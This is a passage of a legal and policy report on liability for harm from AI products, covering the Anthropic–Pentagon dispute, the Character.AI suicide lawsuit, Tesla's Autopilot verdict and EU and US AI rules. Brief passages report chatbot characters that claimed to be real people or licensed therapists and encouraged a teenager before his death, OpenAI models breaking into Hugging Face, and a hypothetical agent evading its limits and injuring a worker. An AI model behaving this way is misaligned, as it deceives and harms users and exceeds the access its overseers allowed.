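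It is unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the penalties by keeping quiet. If Lin is right about the government's motives, Anthropic might have lost only the contract by refusing privately. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on the basis of the limits alone, so silence would not have removed the legal ground for it. Secrecy was also difficult, because in January the press was already covering the negotiations and officials were discussing them publicly. Anthropic's public statement did at least establish that it had refused openly and offered to help with a transition, which later helped it before Lin.

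The lawsuits also matter to other providers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though OpenAI had profited from its rival's exclusion. A group of 38 AI workers told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Few companies will volunteer a warning about an unsafe military use if they might lose their other customers too.

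### When the customer controls the exit

Anthropic never tried to cut off the department. The department decided to leave first, but Hegseth announced that Anthropic would provide service for up to six more months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that time. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead, the government would have tried to force Anthropic to supply its models for a use it considered unsafe, and the contract's rules on notice and termination would have mattered little.

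Microsoft had more freedom than Anthropic when it disabled part of its service to the Israeli military. Israel could move its data to another company, but it could not order American contractors to stop buying Microsoft's software. A provider's own government can be its customer and regulator while also putting pressure on its other customers.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also puts providers in an awkward position. With other customers, a provider that can monitor a deployer and switch off its model is better able to prevent harm. But Henderson's dissent suggests that when the customer is the military, the ability to enforce a limit can itself become grounds for excluding the provider. Anthropic lost its place in the supply chain even though it had no technical means of enforcing its bans.

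Providers may have a better chance if they tie such limits to evidence. A contract could ban a particular use, such as autonomous weapons, only until the model passed an agreed test that the department could run itself. The department would know what it had to prove, and the provider could not add new objections in the middle of an operation. This might have worked for Anthropic's concern about reliability, but it would not have resolved the dispute over mass surveillance, because Anthropic objected to that even if Claude could do it perfectly.

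## Character.AI, Google and who pays when a product causes harm

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about harm that Claude might do in the future. Once a product has hurt somebody, the company that sold it may not have enough money to compensate them, which gives the injured person's lawyers a reason to sue the company's suppliers too.

After her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Character Technologies was the deployer. It had its own model, so Google was a provider only in a loose sense, supplying the computing power and, according to Garcia, much of the underlying technology.

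### What Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. Over the next ten months he withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024, but he found it five days later. He died by suicide shortly after a last exchange with the character, which had asked him to "come home".

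Garcia blamed the app's design as well as the conversations. She said the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and used characters that stammered like people and often insisted they were real. Some of the characters claimed to be licensed therapists.

Her case against Google began with LaMDA, a chatbot model that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed there. They asked to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the company with cloud services, including specialised chips, in return for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Google licensed the company's model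 in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

Google denied any responsibility for the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a spokesperson saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it".

### What the judge allowed

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The companies had asked her to dismiss the case before anyone gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

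Two of Garcia's claims against Google matter to model providers. She argued that Google had made a component of the app and that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it "substantially participates" in building the component into the product and the combination is dangerous. Conway held that Garcia could not rely on Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA, since Google had made that technology public. But Conway thought it was enough that Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

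She contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Another court had found that this was not substantial participation. The contrast isn't entirely convincing, because designing a seat for a particular car looks like closer involvement than renting out chips. Garcia's case is stronger if Google also contributed to the model, which was in dispute.

To hold Google liable for aiding and abetting, Garcia had to show that Character Technologies did something wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google substantially helped. Conway inferred from Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers that Google might have known. As for help, Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. Conway said this distinguished the case from a Supreme Court case about Twitter, which had offered terrorists only the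 service it offered everyone.

Conway also treated the app as a product, so far as Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed. This mattered because strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, applies only to products. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* took the ruling as a sign that software makers now face such claims.

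Garcia and the companies reportedly agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. Neither the ruling nor the settlement establishes that Google or Character Technologies was liable. Conway did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, and companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Her ruling shows what one trial judge thought a plaintiff had to allege, and other courts are free to disagree.

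### When a sound model makes its provider liable

American courts generally protect the maker of a sound component from liability because it cannot inspect every product that uses the component. A firm that sells standard electric motors doesn't have to check the blade guard on every lawnmower that uses one. The firm loses this protection if it participates substantially in designing the mower, because it can then see that the guard is missing.

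A provider that sells the same API to everyone is much like the motor company. It becomes more like the mower's designer if its engineers write the deployer's instructions to the model, train a version of it on the deployer's data, and choose the filters. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, says in its commentary that technical advice alone is not substantial participation. A provider's engineer could therefore explain how to use a safety filter without making the provider responsible for the whole app.

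In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman feared that Conway's reasoning might make any company that supplies a model for someone else's product strictly liable for harm from that product. He thought providers might respond by selling only their own finished products, which would concentrate the industry further.

This reads too much into the order, which still requires either a defective component or substantial participation. But Goldman is right that Conway set a low bar for participation. If renting out chips that a product needs to run counts towards participation, supplying the model surely does too.

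It is also hard to say when a model is sound. If the teddy bear Kumma had harmed a child, the child's lawyer would have argued that the model was defective because OpenAI's safeguards weaken in long conversations. OpenAI could have replied that this was a known limitation and that FoloToy should have designed the toy to keep conversations short. They could both be partly right, which is why juries divide fault by percentages.

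Under the participation rule, reviewing a children's product can increase a provider's risk of being sued, because a provider that tests a toy and suggests changes is more involved in its design than one that does neither. That risk is a poor reason to supply a model for a toy that nobody has tested. Testing prevents injuries, and a provider can limit its involvement by telling the toymaker what failed and leaving the redesign to the toymaker.

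### Negligent entrustment

Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend may have to pay for the crash, even if nothing is wrong with the car. American courts call this negligent entrustment. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use what it supplies in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The reason can be the recipient's youth, inexperience or record of misuse.

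This fits the worst deployers better than component liability does, because the danger comes from the customer rather than the model. Suppose a company uses a model to recommend doses of a heart drug. Twice, the provider learns that the company has removed the doctor's review that the usage policy requires, and both times it restores the company's access without checking anything. If a patient dies after a third removal, the family could argue that the provider had reason to expect it.

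They would still face obstacles. The rule covers physical things that one person hands to another, and a court might refuse to extend it to a service running on the provider's own computers. Some states also apply it only to suppliers who had a right to control the thing at the time of the accident. That restriction would help a car seller, who can't take the car back, much more than a model provider, who can refuse the next request.

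Control also mattered in Conway's discussion of ordinary negligence, because Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is "in a position to control the risk". She thought Garcia's allegations met that test. A provider that can suspend a deployer within minutes will find it hard to argue that it had no control, whereas one that has released its model's weights could make that argument more credibly.

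### Does monitoring increase a provider's liability?

A cautious lawyer might advise a provider not to look closely at what deployers do, because a provider can't be guilty of helping with something it doesn't know about. The law on aiding and abetting gives this advice some support. Conway cited rulings that ignoring "red flags" on a customer's account does not by itself mean a bank had the necessary knowledge. In another case, a Wells Fargo fraud investigator had examined a swindler's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. An appeals court held that the allegations about the bank's knowledge were sufficient, which left Wells Fargo in more legal trouble than the banks that hadn't investigated.

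But a provider can face other claims that do not require actual knowledge:

| Claim against the provider | What the injured person must show about its knowledge |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective component | Nothing |
| Negligence | That the provider should have foreseen the risk |
| Negligent entrustment | That the provider knew, or had reason to know, that this deployer was likely to misuse the model |
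| Aiding and abetting | That the provider actually knew of the deployer's wrongdoing |

Ignorance is a reliable defence only against a claim of aiding and abetting. A provider that sells a standard service is already the least exposed to that claim, because courts do not treat generic business services as substantial help. Avoiding knowledge therefore adds little protection, and it makes it harder for the provider to prevent the injuries that lead to the other claims.

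A provider can't stay ignorant for long. Once PIRG published Kumma's conversations, OpenAI knew about them, whether or not it had been reading the toy's traffic. If it had kept supplying FoloToy for another three months and a child had been hurt, its lawyers could hardly have argued that it didn't know.

The main legal danger for a provider is detecting a problem and carrying on as before. If its classifier flags 400 conversations about self-harm in a tutoring app, a plaintiff's lawyer will eventually read that record. The record mostly helps the provider if it warned the deployer, blocked the replies and suspended the app when that failed. If nobody opened the alerts, the provider would in some cases have been better off legally without the classifier. Before turning on monitoring, a provider should therefore decide who will act on the alerts.

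A provider also need not worry much that suspending a deployer will be treated as an admission of fault. A federal rule of evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. A suspension would probably count as such a measure, though the provider could still be liable for harm that had already happened.

A more serious worry is that Garcia's case might lead companies to do less internal research on risks, or to write less of it down. Google's cautious decision not to release LaMDA became part of the evidence that Google knew the technology was dangerous. Goldman pointed out that Conway could not consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problems since 2021, and that such evidence might have changed the result later in the case. A provider needs to be able to show what it did about each danger it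 found, and the law now requires some of that documentation.

### What indemnities and caps can do

Provider contracts divide the cost of lawsuits between the provider and the deployer. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses from third-party claims. A provider typically asks the deployer to indemnify it against claims arising from the deployer's product or the deployer's breaches of the usage policy. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts, the cap is twelve months' fees.

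Suppose a deployer pays $25,000 a month for a model, the model gives a customer disastrous advice, and the deployer has to compensate the customer. The cap would usually limit the deployer's claim against the provider to $300,000. If the customer sues the provider directly, the deployer's indemnity should cover the provider's legal costs and whatever the provider has to pay the customer.

The customer is not a party to that contract, so neither term reduces what the customer can claim. A provider that owes damages to an injured child must still pay them, and the indemnity only gives it a right to claim the money back from the toymaker afterwards. That right may be incomplete, because many American courts will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly says so.

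An indemnity is also worth only what the deployer can pay. A large hospital company could probably cover a $10 million claim, but a start-up with six employees and eight months of cash could not. Because such a start-up is also less likely to have tested its product properly, the provider has the least protection against the deployers most likely to cause harm.

### Character.AI runs out of money

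Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. By then, multiple families had sued over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Lawsuits were only part of the company's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its cash shortage. Harrison Dupré (2026) also reported significant revenue struggles in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

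The company is selling itself instead of trying to recover. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets under bidding rules that the court approved on 4 November.

A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against the company that files. Injured people become unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and often receive a small fraction of what they are owed. A court can also let a buyer take the business free of most old claims, so the app may keep running while the people it harmed compete for the sale proceeds. But the filing doesn't usually stop lawsuits against other defendants. If Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, a plaintiff with a good claim against both it and Google would have much more reason to pursue Google.

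A provider with an indemnity from the bankrupt company ranks with the other unsecured creditors. American bankruptcy law also disallows some reimbursement claims while they are still contingent, so a provider that expects to pay an injured user but has not yet done so may receive nothing when the court divides the money.

The cap still applies if the deployer goes bankrupt, because it limits what the deployer's estate can recover from the provider. But it doesn't limit claims by the injured user, who is then the main person with a reason to sue.

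Providers can prepare for this by asking a risky deployer to buy liability insurance that also covers the provider, get a guarantee from a wealthier parent company, or put money aside where its other creditors cannot reach it. Insurance is the most practical option for a small company, as long as the policy does not exclude harm caused by AI. It also benefits the injured person, because an insurer generally still has to pay when its customer is bankrupt. It is reasonable to ask for a $5 million policy from a company that wants to give medical advice, but not from every hobbyist.

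### Who pays $10 million?

In an invented example, a company sells a physiotherapy app that uses a provider's model. A user with a back injury tells the app that his legs have gone numb, the app encourages him to keep exercising, and he is left partly paralysed. A jury sets his damages at $10 million and finds the deployer 70% at fault because it removed a warning about numbness. The jury finds the provider 20% at fault because it knew the model tended to encourage users who wanted to continue, and the user 10% at fault because he ignored his doctor's advice to rest.

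The user's own share reduces his claim to $9 million. If the deployer can pay, it ends up paying $7 million and the provider $2 million. If the deployer is bankrupt, the result depends on the state's law.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The provider pays $2 million, and the user loses the other $7 million.

Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $9 million from either defendant. The provider has to pay all of it and can then claim $7 million from the deployer. If unsecured creditors eventually receive five cents on the dollar in the bankruptcy, the provider gets back $350,000.

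Some states compromise by dividing the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the injured person. The provider was twice as much at fault as the user, so it pays two-thirds of the deployer's $7 million, or about $4.67 million, and the user bears the remaining $2.33 million. The provider pays about $6.67 million in total.

Now suppose the deployer had also promised to indemnify the provider in full. This table shows what the provider finally pays if a bankrupt deployer contributes nothing:

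| Rule | Deployer can pay | Deployer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2 million | $2 million |
| Joint and several liability | $2 million | $9 million |
| Missing share divided by fault | $2 million | $6.67 million |
| Several liability with an indemnity | $0 | $2 million |
| Joint and several liability with an indemnity | $0 | $9 million |

The indemnity saves the provider $2 million if the deployer is solvent, but nothing if it is bankrupt. The state's rule matters far more because it can raise the cost of the provider's 20% share from $2 million to $9 million. If the deployer had held a $5 million insurance policy covering the accident, the provider would pay at most $4 million.

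Somebody has to bear the deployer's share, and without joint liability it is a user who was 10% at fault and can no longer walk properly. Making the provider bear it can look unfair when the provider was only 20% at fault, but the provider chose the deployer as a customer, earned money from it, and could have asked about its insurance. The user could do none of this. The main argument against joint liability is that providers might refuse to supply small companies at all, which would protect users from some bad products and deprive them of some good ones.

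### Tesla's 33%

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault this way in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

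The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) noted that McGee would not pay his share because he was not a defendant. He had already settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share, so the apportionment worked like several liability in the invented example.

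The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. Tesla's 33% share of fault did not reduce this sum, which made up more than four-fifths of the total it owed. A provider that estimates its liability by multiplying likely damages by its likely share of fault could badly underestimate it if a jury thinks the provider behaved recklessly.

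Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the victims were bystanders, while most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. The same rule would protect a model provider from claims by many users who deliberately misuse a product, but not from claims by the people those users hurt.

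The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and done more to check that they were paying attention. Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's chip with its own system, so the jury had no outside supplier to blame.

Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. Bloom refused, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that she thought the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

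Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that companies will leave out new safety features if juries can punish them for not adding more (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the court could still reduce or overturn the verdict.

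Tesla's argument about causation is stronger than its argument that the plaintiffs relied on hindsight. Two years before the crash, the NTSB had recommended built-in limits on where such systems work. But such a limit might not have stopped a driver who was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road.

Tesla also challenges the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages it owes, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to the amount of the compensatory award. If it won only the constitutional argument, it would still owe about $85 million in total.

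Electrek reported that a Florida bill would have limited the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March, but its supporters can introduce it again. If legislators gave model providers similar protection, injured people would bear more of the losses that deployers could not cover.

### Europe's new rules

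The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, so a European court won't have to settle the question Conway faced. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in it.

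Liability under the directive is strict. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A teddy bear would therefore have to meet a higher standard than an office assistant. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for products that mainly talk.

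The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, and it can be connected to the product instead of installed in it, so a model behind an API seems to qualify. A provider has a defence if the defect came from the design of the deployer's product or from the deployer's instructions. In the physiotherapy example, the provider would argue that the app was dangerous only because the deployer removed the warning. The user would reply that the model itself was defective because it encouraged people to ignore numbness.

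That argument would matter even more than in much of the United States, because companies liable for the same damage under the directive are jointly and severally liable. If the provider's defence succeeded, it would owe nothing under the directive. If the defence failed and the deployer was bankrupt, the provider could owe the whole $9 million, assuming the court reduced the award by 10% for the user's own fault. The directive would not let the provider exclude or limit its liability to the user by contract.

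The directive also makes it harder for a company to win by keeping technical evidence private. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A provider without records of its model's behavior would find it harder to rebut those presumptions.

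Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that appeared only after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect came from software or updates within their control, or from a failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can usually change it at any time. If the provider learned in March that the model's output included advice to exercise through numbness, and had not fixed this by June, it could not defend itself by showing that the model seemed safe when the app launched.

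## What European and American law requires before harm occurs

Liability law gives a provider a financial reason to act against a dangerous deployer, but it takes effect only after an injury. Most of the laws that apply earlier require the provider to give information to a regulator or to the companies that build on its model. A few also require it to deal with particular kinds of misuse, and one California law can require a cut-off. Hardly any law requires a provider to keep supplying a deployer it wants to drop.

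### Who counts as a provider in Europe

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever the seller is based. It distinguishes a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, from an AI system, a product that people can use. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text.

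In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. FoloToy sold its talking bear under its own name, so it would be a provider, or, in the Act's full term, a "downstream provider". A nursery that bought the bear for its playroom would be a deployer. In ordinary usage, however, FoloToy is the deployer and the nursery is a professional user.

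The difference matters because the Act places most duties for a finished product on the company that sells it, even if another company trained the model inside it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would help little in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### What a provider must tell a deployer

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give deployers enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, the provider's usage policy, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

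A deployer must therefore receive a description of the contractual envelope. The Act is vaguer about the tested envelope. Test results go into a separate file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models, and the minimum list of information for deployers doesn't mention them. But a deployer can hardly understand a model's limitations if the provider doesn't disclose a serious one. A toymaker, for example, needs to know about OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

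The rule would not yet have helped FoloToy, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the rule unless the model is among the most powerful.

Article 53 doesn't require a provider that has passed on its usage policy to check whether anyone follows it. Deployers can complain to the AI Office if a model provider breaches its duties under the Act, and Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the Commission has opened a channel for these complaints. Those duties don't include supplying a particular customer.

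### When a customer takes over the provider's duties

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, as with software that screens job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Suppose a company sells a general office assistant, and a hospital sets it up to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Under Article 25, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the assistant's purpose, and the seller stops being the provider of that system. A company also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

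The original seller must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the seller has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under this exception, a company that bans medical use but never checks for it owes less help than one that allows medical use and supports it properly. Legislators could fix this by limiting the exception to companies that take reasonable steps to enforce their bans.

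If a deployer builds a high-risk product on another company's model, the two must also agree in writing on what information, access and assistance the deployer will get. The agreement would be a natural place to say when the provider may stop supplying the model, but the Act doesn't require that.

Shops have a stronger duty to intervene than model providers do. A distributor with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules must stop selling it until it complies. The distributor must also correct, withdraw or recall units it has already sold, or make sure that another responsible company does. A professional user must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed. The Act puts no matching duty on the company that provides the model inside the system. A shop might therefore have to stop selling a toy while the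 model provider lawfully kept answering requests from toys already sold, even though only the provider could silence those toys within minutes.

### Incident reports from the largest models

Article 55 adds duties for models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread widely through products built on the model.

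The EU AI Act comes close to requiring a provider to police its customers, because it names the use of a model as one source of systemic risk. If a deployer's AI laboratory assistant were giving strangers detailed help with a biological weapon, a provider that knew and did nothing would struggle to show that it was reducing the risk. The provider could block the dangerous answers instead of cutting off the deployer. A badly designed diet app that harms a few users would probably not count as a systemic risk.

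The reporting duty is broader. The provider must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Because the definition refers to systems and not only to models, it covers harm from a deployer's product, even if only one person is harmed.

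However, the provider may not hear about the victim. A professional user must report a serious incident to the seller of a high-risk system, and the seller must report it to a national authority. The Act does not expressly require either of them to tell the model provider, so a provider that wants to know should put that duty in its contract.

An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how well reporting works. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office may have known more than he did, but if he was right, OpenAI either reported the incident late or didn't think it had to report it.

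### The Commission's power over a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to back its powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

This power is badly suited to stopping a single bad deployer, because withdrawing the model would also take it away from everyone who used it properly. A national authority can instead act against the deployer's app. If that authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, the AI Office can get the information and must respond within 30 days.

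The Commission can also make binding any commitments that a provider offers during talks about a systemic risk. If a provider promised to vet every customer that wanted a model for virology, for instance, the Commission could turn that voluntary policy into a legal duty.

Enforcement may be slow. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Gao cites a parliamentary briefing that found only eight member states had notified the Commission of their national contact points by March, seven months after the deadline. In October, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

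### What applies in December 2026

The July amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that they did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers. The amendments also added bans that took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

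| Rule in the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation for deployers (Article 53) | In force, with extra time until August 2027 for models marketed before August 2025 |
| Risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models (Article 55) | In force, with the same extra time for older models |
| Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn (Article 93) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
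| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Transfer of duties to a new provider (Article 25) and other high-risk rules | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as those with an imminent risk of death or injury.

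California's SB 53 can cover harm in a deployer's product, because it counts supplying a model for others to combine with their own software as deployment. But few such harms would qualify as reportable incidents. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the event must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

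A single injury can be enough to require a report if the developer loses control of the model. For example, the developer might have to report an injury if an AI agent in a deployer's warehouse software evaded its limits and drove a forklift into a worker. The developer almost certainly would not have to report an injury to a child whose AI teddy bear told them where to find knives, because giving bad advice is not a loss of control.

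SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also lets any member of the public report incidents, including deployers and their customers. CalMatters (2025) noted that people cannot obtain these reports through public-records requests, but that the state will begin publishing summaries in 2027. The law does not require a developer to suspend a customer after reporting an incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds also concern catastrophic harm, so it speeds up reporting more than it broadens what the law covers.

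Congress could override both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Bills to override some of those laws were still proposals in autumn 2026. If Congress passed one without a federal reporting duty, a provider might have to report less about its deployers than it does now.

### Where the law requires a response to misuse

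The EU's new bans are the clearest European example of a law that requires safeguards before harm occurs. A company may not market a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the company sees or others report. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions filters, usage restrictions and abuse-detection systems as possible measures.

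Suppose a deployer builds a face-swapping app on a provider's image generator, and schoolgirls report that classmates are using it to make fake nude images of them. If the generator is a system under the Act, the provider can't safely ignore those reports. It could block such images or, if the deployer kept getting around the block, cut the deployer off. A provider that offers only a model through an API might argue that the deployer's app is the system and that the ban applies to the deployer alone. Courts will have to decide whether and when that argument holds.

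California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, can require a provider to cut off a deployer. It makes large providers of image, video and audio generators put hidden labels in what their systems produce and require their licensees to keep the labelling working. As enacted, the law gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence after discovering that a licensee has disabled the labels. No comparable deadline applies when a deployer disables a filter that protects children from sexual conversations, which is much more harmful.

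American federal law also requires many online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. This reporting duty can cover material that reaches a provider through a deployer's app. It is easier to justify than a general duty to monitor, because staff can usually recognise the material without knowing anything about the product.

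### Can a deployer insist on being supplied?

The EU's Data Act makes it easier to change cloud provider. A customer can give up to two months' notice, and the old provider must then keep the service running and help with the move, normally for up to 30 days. A hosted model may well count as a cloud service under the Act, since it gives customers on-demand access to shared computing resources. But the customer has to start the process, a point Constantin made about Cursor, which wanted to stay with OpenAI.

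Another part of the Data Act might help a deployer that loses its supplier. It presumes that a term is unfair if one company imposed it on another and it allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. Whether the notice is reasonable depends partly on how long the customer needs to find an alternative. However, the rule covers terms about data, and a court might decide that it doesn't apply to a right to end model access. The EU was also revising the Data Act in a separate package, which was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

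A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces and app stores to explain why they are suspending a seller, and normally to give 30 days' notice before ending the relationship. The regulation doesn't cover an ordinary model API, because the API doesn't connect deployers with customers. It might cover a store that a provider runs for other companies' chatbots.

The Digital Services Act similarly requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer for illegal content or a breach of their terms. This rule would have applied to Parler's dispute with AWS had it happened in Europe after the law took effect. A model provider that generates a reply and keeps no copy is hard to classify as a host, though it might be one for files it stores for a deployer. The Act also requires online platforms to warn and then suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, but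 European legislators have not extended that duty to model providers in general.

Competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to supply others. In Europe, a company that wanted access traditionally had to show that it could not compete without that access. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement for platforms that a dominant company built for other companies' apps. A deployer could argue that a model API is such a platform. It would still have to prove that the provider was dominant, which is difficult while several companies sell models of similar quality.

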